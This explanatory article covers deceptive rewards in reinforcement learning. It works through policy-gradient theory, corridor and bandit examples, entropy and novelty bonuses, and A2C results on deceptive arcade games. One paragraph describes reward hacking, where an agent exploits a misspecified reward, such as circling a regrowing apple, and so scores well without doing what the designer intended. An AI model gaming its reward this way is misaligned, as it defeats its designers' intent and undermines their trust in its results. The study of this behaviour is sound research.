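# Deceptive rewards in reinforcement learning: how agents get trapped and which exploration methods free them

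## What a deceptive reward is and how policy-gradient agents learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the task's designer attaches to events such as reaching an exit or scoring a point. A deceptive reward is a small, easily reached reward that draws the agent away from a larger one elsewhere in the same task. The small reward is an intended part of the task, but it misleads agents because most of them improve little by little from their own experience, and early on that experience contains the small reward far more often than the large one.

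Wang, Wu and colleagues built a grid maze of this kind in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance* (2024). The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves one square at a time. An apple in the upper-left room, the near goal, is worth 2 points, and a treasure in the upper-middle room, the far goal, is worth 10. The attempt ends as soon as the agent collects either. They trained two widely used algorithms, A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), on the maze and averaged the results over eight runs. Both learned to collect the apple and kept collecting it.

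Deceptive rewards usually trap the agent, but not always. *Adaptive trajectory-constrained exploration strategy for deep reinforcement learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two other mazes with a misleading near goal, PPO reached the far goal at rates of 0.27 and 0.34.

### States, returns and advantages

The standard definitions appear in Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (in the maze, its coordinates), takes an action $a_t$ (one of four moves), receives a reward $r_t$ and arrives in the next state. An episode is one run of this process from the start to a terminal state. The return from step $t$ is the sum of all later rewards,

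$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes these probabilities, hence the notation $\pi_\theta$.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state.

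All of these quantities depend on the agent's current policy. Walking through a doorway that leads towards the treasure is worth nearly 10 points to an agent that knows the rest of the way. But if the agent wanders at random beyond the door and almost never reaches the treasure, walking through is worth close to nothing, and a step towards the apple has the higher advantage. This low estimate is accurate because the agent's current policy is poor.

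The discount factor also determines whether the far goal is better. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 is worth more than a reward of 2 only if it is fewer than about 160 steps further away, since $0.99^{160}$ is roughly 0.2. Beyond that distance, the apple is the right choice by the agent's own objective, so its reward is not deceptive.

### The policy gradient, A2C and PPO

A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions that did better than expected in the agent's own recent episodes and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to change the parameters:

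$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over a batch of recorded time steps, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the change of parameters that makes the recorded action more likely, and $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of that action's advantage. Suppose the agent expects 1 point from the start of the maze. If we ignore discounting, an episode that ends at the apple returns 2, so its opening move gets an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely. An episode that runs out of time returns 0, so its opening move gets −1, even if the agent was two squares short of the treasure.

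A2C obtains the advantage from a second learned function, the critic, which estimates the value of each state with its own parameters $\theta_v$. After up to a fixed number of steps $k$, the algorithm computes

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V_{\theta_v}(s_{t+k}) - V_{\theta_v}(s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t.$$

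The sum holds the rewards the agent received, the next term is the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and the last term is the critic's estimate from before any of those rewards arrived. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. Mnih and colleagues introduced the method in an asynchronous form, A3C, in which parallel copies of the agent update shared parameters independently. A2C is the synchronous version. The critic trains on the same episodes as the policy, so it has no data to support a high estimate near a treasure that no episode has reached.

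PPO addresses a practical weakness of this scheme. Several updates on one batch can change the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO therefore compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, through the ratio $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)$, and maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

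The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. For an action that had probability 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 if the advantage is positive, and decreases below 0.08 if it is negative. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the full penalty when the ratio has moved in the harmful direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. Clipping makes learning stable but does not encourage the agent to explore.

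### What the agent visits decides what it can learn

A2C and PPO are on-policy methods, so they learn only from episodes that the current policy produces. In PPO, parallel actors collect a batch of data by running the policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm makes several passes over that batch, then discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy. Any change in the agent's behaviour therefore changes the data it learns from next.

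The state-visitation distribution makes this precise. It is the share of time that a policy spends in each state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the discounted form

$$d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid s_0, \pi),$$

in which $s_0$ is the starting state, the probability is that of being in $s$ at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Raw visit counts follow an undiscounted version, as *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) explains, and replacing one by the other biases the gradient. The gap can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit at step 150 has about 22 per cent of the weight of a visit at step 0 in the discounted form, but it counts in full on a map of visited squares.

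In the simplest case, where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the gradient is a product:

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}(s_0)}{\partial \pi(a|s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

If the agent never visits a state, the first factor is zero and that state contributes nothing to the gradient, however valuable the right action there would be. If the agent visits the state but rarely goes on to collect the reward it can lead to, $Q^\pi$ is small.

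A vanishing gradient normally suggests that there is nothing left to improve. Agarwal and colleagues prove when that inference holds. The gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the current one is at most the largest first-order improvement still on offer, multiplied by

$$\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}_{s_0}(s)}{d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)}.$$

This ratio compares how often the best policy visits a state with how often the current policy does. An agent that goes straight to the apple almost never enters the squares on the way to the treasure, so the ratio is enormous and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The gradient can be close to zero even though the agent earns 8 points less than it could. Researchers call such a policy a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it although a quite different policy is better.

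Bad luck in sampling is not the only cause. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study exact gradients in a bandit, a task with a single state and a few actions to choose from. Under the usual softmax policy, each action has a score $\theta(a)$ that determines its probability, and the score changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta(a) = \pi(a)\,A(a).$$

In the paper's example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is then about 0.15, so the best action has an advantage of 0.85 and the second-best 0.75. Policy gradient strengthens each action at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the second-best. The second-best action gains more than four times as fast because the policy picks it five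 times as often. Ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape the resulting trap. It provably escapes eventually, but the time this takes can grow exponentially.

In a maze, the policy also determines which states the agent visits, which creates another feedback loop. In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues describe how frequent success at a nearby goal confines later exploration to the region around it.

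### Entropy bonuses and intrinsic rewards

Programmers commonly add an entropy bonus to the objective, a term $\beta H(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t))$ with $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Mnih and colleagues found that it discouraged early convergence on poor deterministic policies. The bonus keeps individual actions random in the states the agent already visits, but this seldom produces a long, directed sequence of actions. It also shifts the optimum, since the agent gives up some reward for randomness.

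An intrinsic reward, or novelty bonus, is extra reward that the algorithm adds when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. The agent maximises $r(s,a) + \lambda\, b(s)$, where $b$ measures unfamiliarity and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A common choice is $b(s) = 1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$ so far. In the apple-and-treasure maze, PPO with this bonus was the only one of the five comparison methods to reach the treasure, though its learning was unstable.

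### Sparse, deceptive and misspecified rewards

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so the learner seldom gets any signal. If every episode in a batch returns 0 and the critic expects 0, every advantage is 0, and so is the estimated policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the vanishing gradient with a chain of states that has a single reward at its far end.

A deceptive reward is correctly specified, but its nearest or earliest part leads the learner away from the best policy. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) uses one maze with two rewards, and under both the best policy is to leave the maze. Walking straight towards the exit leads into an obstacle, and the agent must first move back to get round it. In the sparse version, the agent loses 1 point per step until it gets out. This penalty is the same everywhere,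 so it doesn't indicate which way to go. In the deceptive version, the agent loses points equal to its distance from the exit at every step and gains 10,000 on arrival. This reward always favours moving closer to the exit, which is the wrong direction at the obstacle.

For example, PPO trained with a distance-based reward in the maze from *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) consistently learned to exploit a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. Many tasks have rewards that are both sparse and deceptive. In the apple-and-treasure maze, only two kinds of square give a reward, so the agent must first find one by chance, and it usually finds the apple.

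A misspecified reward differs from a deceptive one in that the highest-scoring behaviour is not what the designer wanted. If the apple grew back and gave 2 points each time, and the episode never ended, circling the apple tree would score more than reaching the treasure. An agent that did so would have solved the task as written. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deceptive Games* that exhaustive search makes deception impossible, because it would find the best strategy. Better exploration therefore helps against deception, but with a misspecified reward it can lead the agent to the unwanted behaviour sooner.

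A policy can learn more slowly from a correct reward than from an incorrect one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a policy that trains on the true reward and concentrates on a mediocre output. Nearly all samples then earn the same reward, so advantages shrink towards zero and learning stalls. With a faulty reward that scores the mediocre output low, the policy moves directly to the best output.

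### From evolutionary search to deceptive games

The idea of deception predates deep reinforcement learning and comes from evolutionary computation, a family of methods that vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the fittest. Anderson and colleagues describe deception as well defined and relatively well studied in that field, where some researchers have claimed that only deceptive optimisation problems are hard. These problems are hard for evolutionary algorithms because the algorithms rely on similar solutions having similar scores, an assumption that Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) call locality in *"Superstition" in the Network*. If very bad solutions surround a very good one, an evolutionary algorithm is less likely to find it than random search is. One response was novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently and ignores their score.

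Anderson and colleagues applied the idea to video games in 2018. They defined deceptive games as those whose reward structure or other features lead the agent away from a globally optimal policy. They gave the agents full access to the rules and the current state, so that hidden information could not explain a failure. In their "greed trap", a small early reward lures the player into an action that makes a larger one unobtainable. In their game *SisterSaviour*, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only a player who has rescued all three hostages can defeat the enemies, which are worth 14 points each.

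The agents in that study planned ahead with a model of the game. Each was misled by several kinds of deception, but the kinds differed between agents. Whether a reward is deceptive therefore depends on how the agent learns or searches, and a task that traps one algorithm may be easy for another. Bontrager and colleagues later trained A2C on four of the games, several of which reliably misled it.

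## A corridor with two rewards: why the gradient settles on the nearer one

A corridor with two exits shows how a deceptive reward traps a policy-gradient agent, and it is simple enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in a cell where it can move left or right. Moving left ends the episode with a reward of 1. Moving right leads through $n$ further cells, and in each one the agent must move right again. A wrong move ends the episode with a reward of 0, while the last correct move gives a reward of 6. Rewards are not discounted, so the far reward is six times the near one at any distance.

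Let $x$ be the probability of moving right at the start and $y$ the probability of moving right in each later cell. The later cells begin alike and receive equal updates, so a single $y$ describes them all. The expected return is

$$J = (1-x) + 6\,x\,y^n,$$

and its slope in $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = 6y^n - 1.$$

The term $6y^n$ is the value of entering the corridor at the agent's current skill level. An untrained agent has $x = y = 0.5$. The value of entering is 0.375 with four cells and 0.012 with nine, which gives slopes of −0.625 and −0.988. Both slopes are negative, so the first gradient step moves the agent towards the near goal.

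The slope becomes positive when $y^n$ exceeds one sixth, which requires a $y$ above about 0.64 for four cells and 0.82 for nine. The agent therefore has to reach that $y$ while it is still learning to avoid the corridor.

### Why the short corridor recovers and the long one does not

A neural network or table stores a probability as a logit, an unbounded number that a squashing function turns into a value between 0 and 1. Let the start have logit $u$, with $x = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and let each later cell have its own logit $v$. Writing $F = 6y^n$ for the value of entering, the chain rule gives

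$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = x(1-x)(F-1), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = x\,F\,(1-y).$$

The factor $x$ in the second expression causes the problem, because the agent learns about the corridor in proportion to how often it enters, and it enters less and less often.

With four cells, this does little harm. Under exact gradient ascent with a step size of 1, $x$ falls from 0.50 to 0.46, 0.43 and 0.40, while $y$ rises from 0.50 to 0.52, 0.55 and 0.57. After six steps, $x$ has reached its lowest point, 0.36, $y$ is 0.66, and the slope is positive. By the eleventh step, the agent enters the corridor more often than not.

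With nine cells, the first step lowers $u$ by 0.247 and raises each $v$ by only 0.003. To see what follows, treat the number of steps $t$ as continuous. Since $F$ changes at the rate $nF(1-y)$ for each unit of change in $v$, we get $dF/dt = nF^2(1-y)^2x$, or more simply

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{F}\right) = -n(1-y)^2\,x.$$

Meanwhile, $dx/dt = -x^2(1-x)^2(1-F)$. When $x$ is small and $F$ is near zero, the right-hand side is close to $-x^2$, so $x \approx 1/t$.

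Recovery requires $1/F$ to fall from 85.3 to 1. For it to fall even to 10, the values of $x$ over all steps must sum to at least 33, because the multiplier $n(1-y)^2$ is never more than 2.25. But the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ steps is only about $\ln T$, so each further unit takes almost three times as many steps as the one before. Even with a cautious allowance for $x$ falling slightly more slowly as $F$ rises, this first part alone takes more than $10^{12}$ steps. Following the equations until the slope turns positive gives about $10^{20}$ steps. In the four-cell corridor, $1/F$ starts at 2.7, so a few steps with $x$ around 0.4 are enough.

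| | Four cells | Nine cells |
|---|---|---|
| Value of entering when $y = 0.5$ | 0.375 | 0.012 |
| Initial slope in $x$ | −0.625 | −0.988 |
| $y$ at which the slope turns positive | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Exact unit steps until it does | 6 | more than $10^{12}$ |
| Random episodes per visit to the far goal | 32 | 1,024 |

In theory the nine-cell agent escapes, because the sum of $1/t$ has no upper limit. Convergence theorems for softmax policies, which turn logits into probabilities in this way, often likewise guarantee eventual success but allow it to take extremely long. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound for tasks with a single state. It guarantees that after $t$ exact steps the policy is within $5/(c^2t)$ of the best return, where $c$ is the lowest probability of the best action during training. The guarantee holds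 however small $c$ is, but if $c$ sank to $10^{-20}$, as $x$ does in the long corridor, the bound would be uninformative for the first $10^{40}$ steps.

### What sampling adds

In practice, an agent estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. With nine cells, an untrained agent reaches the far goal only if it moves right ten times in a row, which happens on average once in 1,024 episodes. About 91 per cent of 100-episode batches contain no such success, so every episode in them returns 1 or 0, as it would if the far goal did not exist.

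Training for longer hardly helps. Suppose the agent makes one unit-sized update after every episode and $x$ follows the exact curve. In a million episodes, it enters the corridor about 15 times, and the chance that at least one of these visits ends at the far goal is about 3 per cent. Sampling replaces the exact gradient's tiny push in the right direction at every step with a long run of zeros and, very rarely, a large push.

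*Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) isolates this sampling problem in a corridor with no near goal. The corridor has 15 tiles, each move succeeds with probability 0.3, and only the last tile gives a reward. A single parameter sets the probability of moving right on every tile. The return peaks only when the agent always moves right, so there is no other local optimum. The paper estimates the gradient from eight episodes of 100 steps each. When the agent seldom moves right, usually none of the episodes reaches the last tile, and the estimate is then exactly zero. Adding a near goal would make this worse, because the gradient would then steadily push the agent away from the far end.

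### Committing too early

The long corridor traps the agent even when it has perfect information. Sampling can also trap an agent in tasks where the exact gradient would lead it quickly to the best action. Most of the theory on sampling concerns the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how softmax probabilities respond to their logits, removing the factor that makes ordinary updates tiny for rare actions. Researchers often interpret PPO as an approximation to this method.

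Given exact values, the natural gradient solves the long corridor almost at once. Each cell's logit changes by the difference in expected return between the right move and the wrong one, with no factor of $x$. After one unit step, the logit has risen by 6 in the last cell and by 3 in the cell before it. After two steps, $F$ is about 1.4 and the slope at the start is positive. But the agent would need to know the value of a correct move in the last cell, which it at first reaches in one episode out of 512.

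The natural gradient can lead an agent to the worse action when it is estimated from samples. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a bandit with two actions, which gave rewards of 1 and 0. An algorithm usually subtracts a baseline from each reward before updating, and in A2C the critic supplies that baseline. Chung and colleagues deliberately fixed the baseline at −1, which turned the rewards into 2 and 1. Because both were positive, whichever action the agent sampled became more likely. They ran the experiment 100 times at each of three step sizes, and the share of runs that ended on the action with no reward rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

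A low baseline makes the agent repeat what it has just done, which is called committal behaviour, whereas a high baseline makes it turn away from its recent choices and try others. Differences in gradient noise, the usual explanation for why baselines help, do not account for these results. In a bandit paying 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the least noisy baseline settled on the 0.7 action, because that baseline can lie below 0.7. None of the 15 runs with the value function as baseline did so, although their updates were noisier. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that a value baseline lets the sampled natural gradient converge to the best policy, and attributed this to less aggressive updates.

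Chung and colleagues also tested a four-room grid with deceptive goals. Two rooms next to the starting room held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room held one worth 1. They computed action values exactly, so only the baseline and which actions were sampled could cause failure. Over 50 runs per setting, policies with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck on worse routes. With the lowest baseline, agents settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave better returns, but these agents did not fully converge on the best route.

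Mei and colleagues turned the idea into a measurable property, the committal rate. Imagine that the agent samples the same action $a$ forever, and ask how fast the probability of doing anything else shrinks. If it shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$, the committal rate is $\alpha$. They prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if its rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. The boundary comes from the chance of never trying anything else, which is a product of probabilities:

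$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = 0, \qquad \prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

In the first case the agent will eventually try another action, while in the second it has an even chance of repeating the same action forever. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The natural gradient without a suitable baseline has an infinite rate, because each repetition raises the action's logit by a fixed amount and the other actions' probabilities shrink exponentially.

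This leads to a trade-off between speed and reliability. Among a broad class of algorithms that have no outside information about which action is best, any that converges faster than $1/t$ has a positive probability of settling on the wrong action. Mei and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why PPO succeeds with some random seeds and fails with others, but the explanation is partial because their proofs assume noiseless rewards and leave out PPO's clipping. It does justify training several times and keeping the best run. If each run has an independent 22 per cent chance of failing, all three runs in a set of three fail only about 1 per cent of the time. Extra seeds help much less in the nine-cell corridor, where nearly every run fails in the same way.

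Ordinary softmax policy gradient avoids permanent commitment but escapes slowly, as in the three-action bandit described earlier. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) credits Mei and others with identifying two faults of softmax in 2020, slow convergence and a sensitivity to the starting parameters that they likened to a gravity well. Mei and Osband propose keeping the softmax but weighting each term of the gradient by a function of the action's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, which is large for improbable actions. Rare actions then keep their influence only if they do well.

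In its extreme form, the method drops every action with a negative advantage. With an exact on-policy gradient in the nine-cell corridor, $x$ would then fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead of $1/t$, so its values would add up much faster and recovery would take several thousand steps. The agent would still move away from the far goal at first, and with sampled episodes it would have to find that goal by chance. Mei and Osband also construct a case in which their method stops at an inferior policy because several states share parameters, as states do in any neural network.

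### When policy gradient does reach the best policy

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a close relative of the corridor. An agent starts at the left end of a chain of $N$ states and can move left or right. Each period has a cost of 1 at the left end, 2 in any state between the ends and 0 at the right end. Over a long enough horizon, the best policy is to walk right and stay there. Yet they show that always moving left is a local optimum. Under that policy the agent never leaves the first state, so no other state contributes to the gradient. In the first state, moving right for one period has a higher cost than staying, so the gradient favours staying.

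The remedy is to start episodes in a wider range of states. Bhandari and Russo require the start distribution to give some weight to every part of the state space that the best policy visits. A task with finitely many states meets this condition if an episode can begin in any of them. If the policy can also set its action probabilities freely in each state, every stationary point (a policy that following the gradient cannot improve further) is a global optimum.

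The effect appears in the nine-cell corridor. Suppose a tenth of all episodes begin in each of the ten cells. An agent placed in the last cell needs one correct move to collect 6, so its logit there gets an initial push of about 0.30 per step. Under the ordinary start, the push was 0.003 and shrank with $x$. Once the agent has learned the last cell, the one before it becomes valuable, and learning spreads backwards to the start. Simulators often allow such resets. Some exploration algorithms create a wide start distribution themselves with a policy cover, a collection of policies that together reach many states.

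The theorem's assumption that action probabilities can be chosen freely in each state is also a real restriction. Bhandari and Russo give an example with two states, left and right, in which staying left incurs a penalty of 1 per period, staying right incurs none, and switching incurs a penalty of 2. A single number sets the probability of choosing "right" in both states. If that number starts low, gradient descent drives it to zero and the agent ends up on the left permanently. Staying in the current state would be better, but that policy needs a different action in each state, which a single number cannot express. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they also share parameters between states, so the theorem does not automatically cover them.

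Even when the theorem applies, it sets no time limit. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task in which episodes start uniformly over all states, the initial policy chooses uniformly among at most three actions, and the gradients are exact. With step size $\eta$ and $|\mathcal S|$ states, softmax policy gradient needs at least

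$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations to come within 0.07 of the best average value, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The discount factor $\gamma$ appears in an exponent of an exponent, so a longer horizon is extremely costly.

The task is again a chain with early exits. In each main state, one action gives a reward of about 0.5 and ends the episode. The best action gives no immediate reward but leads to a reward of nearly 1 if the agent also acts well in later states. Until it does, the exit has the higher expected reward, and the probability of the best action keeps falling. It recovers only after the agent has nearly mastered the state two places further along. By then the probability is so low that recovery takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time that state needed. Ignoring constants, if one state took 1,000 steps, the state two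 places before it would take at least about 32,000, the one two places before that 5.6 million, and the fourth in this sequence 13 billion.

Li and colleagues designed this case to be a worst case, and it does not show that ordinary tasks are as bad. It separates two difficulties that the corridor combines. A wide start distribution ensures that the agent visits every state, but a good action can still lose probability while the agent handles its consequences badly. With exact values, the natural gradient avoids this slowdown, which Li and colleagues suggest helps explain PPO's practical success.

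### Two agents that settle for less

The same kind of trap can arise with only one state. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, consider two cooperating agents that choose between actions $a$ and $b$ at the same time. Both receive 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If the first agent picks $a$ with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the expected reward is

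$$J = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

The slope is $3q - 1$ in $p$ and $3p - 1$ in $q$. When both probabilities are below one third, both slopes are negative, and gradient ascent leads to $p = q = 0$ and a reward of 1. Neither agent gains by switching to $a$ alone there. Starting from $p = q = 0.5$, both slopes are positive and gradient ascent reaches the reward of 2, so the result depends on the initial policy.

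The corridor has a similar structure. Moving right at the start is worthwhile only if the later moves are good, just as choosing $a$ is worthwhile only if the partner does too. In the corridor, however, a single agent can start halfway down and practise the later moves. The two agents already visit their only state at every step, so a wider start distribution would not help them. A central controller that chose both actions together would avoid the trap, because it could raise the probability of the pair $(a,a)$ directly.

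### What clipping and entropy bonuses change

In the corridor, PPO's clipping only briefly slows the agent's shift toward the near goal. With the usual limit of 20 per cent and a starting probability of 0.5, making a move left more likely improves the objective only up to a probability of 0.60 on the first batch, 0.72 on the second and 0.86 on the third. After that the upper limit no longer matters, since even a rise to 1 is an increase of less than 20 per cent.

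Clipping does matter when the agent has to recover from favoring the nearer reward, because the limit that prevents overreaction to a single batch also restricts learning from a rare success. If the probability of moving right has fallen to 0.01 and a lucky episode reaches the far goal, the clipped objective rewards an increase to only 0.012. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 22 such batches, each containing a success. At $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0.5$, a success occurs once in about 51,000 episodes.

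An entropy bonus works differently because it changes the objective. Add $\beta$ times the entropy of the first decision to the return. The slope in the start logit becomes $x(1-x)(F - 1 - \beta u)$, and for a fixed $F$ the policy comes to rest at

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-F)/\beta}}.$$

The bonus therefore keeps $x$ above a minimum, but that minimum depends very strongly on $\beta$. In the untrained nine-cell corridor, it is about $10^{-43}$ for $\beta = 0.01$, 0.00005 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.12 for $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent keeps entering the corridor, but if $y = 0.5$ it would reach the far goal only once in about 4,200 episodes, because nine random moves are seldom all correct.

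A large bonus creates a problem of its own. If the objective counts the entropy of every decision along the way, its best policy takes each complete route with a probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the route's reward. The nine-cell corridor has one route to the far goal, one to the near goal and nine that end in a wrong turn. The best policy under this objective therefore reaches the far goal with probability

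$$\frac{e^{6/\beta}}{e^{6/\beta}+e^{1/\beta}+9}.$$

For $\beta = 0.5$ this is above 99.9 per cent. It falls to 65 per cent for $\beta = 2$ and to only 30 per cent for $\beta = 4$, where wrong turns make up 61 per cent. The bonus misleads the agent here because success requires a precise sequence of moves, and the number of routes that end in failure grows with the length of the corridor.

In the two-agent game, an entropy bonus can remove the bad optimum. With a weight of 1 on each agent's entropy, the only resting point is $p = q \approx 0.80$, which earns about 1.33, more than the trap but well short of 2. If the designer then switches the bonus off, both slopes are positive and the pair climbs to the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for networks of agents under certain conditions, a strong enough bonus restores convergence to a global optimum, though of the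 modified objective.

Bolland and colleagues describe the same compromise for exploration bonuses in general. A useful bonus should leave the objective with a single peak close to the best policy for the original reward. They use an older theorem to show that these aims conflict, because a bonus that never shifts the best policy in any task leaves the objective unchanged, including its local optima. In one example, a car starts on the higher of two valley floors and earns more on the lower one, beyond a hill. A bonus for visiting positions evenly, with a weight of 0.1, removed the local optimum and kept the new best policy's return within 1 unit of the original best. With a weight of 1, the peak moved too far from the original best policy.

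Bolland and colleagues' experiments with neural networks on small grid mazes had mixed results. Agents lost 1 point for each move, lost nothing for standing still and earned 1,000 for reaching the target. In several mazes, agents trained on the reward alone often learned to stand still. An entropy bonus on actions and a bonus on visited positions both stopped this, but agents with the action bonus tended to end up choosing their moves uniformly at random. In an empty 8-by-8 room and a four-room maze, agents trained on the reward alone did well, and both bonuses lowered the final return. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving, leaving the target as the only source of reward, two of the mazes yielded a good policy only with the bonus on visited positions. Randomness in individual actions was not enough to find the target there. This is the same randomness that disappears in the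 "entropy collapse" of language-model training.

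## Four video games built to mislead an A2C agent

In 2019, Bontrager and colleagues trained A2C on four small arcade games with deliberately misleading rewards. Rewards in these games can grow, arrive late or turn into penalties, so an agent can fail in ways that are impossible in the corridor.

The games run in General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a framework with over 150 simple two-dimensional games. A2C received only screen pixels as input and trained for five million frames with each of five random seeds. In trial runs of 20 million frames, agents had normally converged within two million. The team then averaged the scores of about 150 plays per game and watched videos to see what the agents were doing.

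Six planning programs played the same games without training, but they had a forward model, a simulator that predicts the result of each action. They had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, had called such a comparison "apples and oranges", since each side has a large advantage that the other lacks. The best planner's score is therefore more useful for showing what score is possible in a game than for judging A2C.

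| Game | A2C | Best planner | Type of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 (three planners) | Lack of hierarchical understanding |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 (YBCriber) | same |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 (YBCriber) | same |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.12 (Return42) | Delayed reward |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 (aStar) | Delayed gratification |
| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 8.75 (NovelTS) | Subverted generalisation |

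A2C can handle ordinary games in this framework. Torrado and colleagues found that it scored 77 points in *Aliens*, compared with 80.4 for the best planner, and 1,200 in *Seaquest*, compared with the best planner's 638. But it scored 0 in *Frogs*, where the only reward comes from winning.

### DeceptiCoins

The player starts between two paths to the exit. One has a coin or two close by, and the other has more coins further away. A wall closes behind the player, so the choice is final. The best strategy is to take the path with more coins. The three levels have the same choice at increasing sizes.

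A2C learned to take the higher-reward path on level 1, needed several times longer to learn it on level 2, and settled on the lower-reward path on level 3. The paper's results section describes level 2 as solved, but its conclusion does not. On that level, three planners scored exactly 2.0 and the best scored 4.0. If those are the values of the two paths, A2C's score of 3.79 means it took the higher-reward path in about 90 per cent of plays.

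Level 3 closely resembles the corridor, where the gradient pulls the agent toward the nearer reward. An untrained agent starts next to the easy path and usually takes it. To find out what the other path is worth, it must complete a long series of moves. The other path is still worth more after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in a copy of OpenAI's A2C code on Hugging Face, 4 points are worth more than 2 unless they come at least 69 steps later, and these levels are small. The same code gives the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01, which was far too little to keep the agent exploring in the nine-cell corridor.

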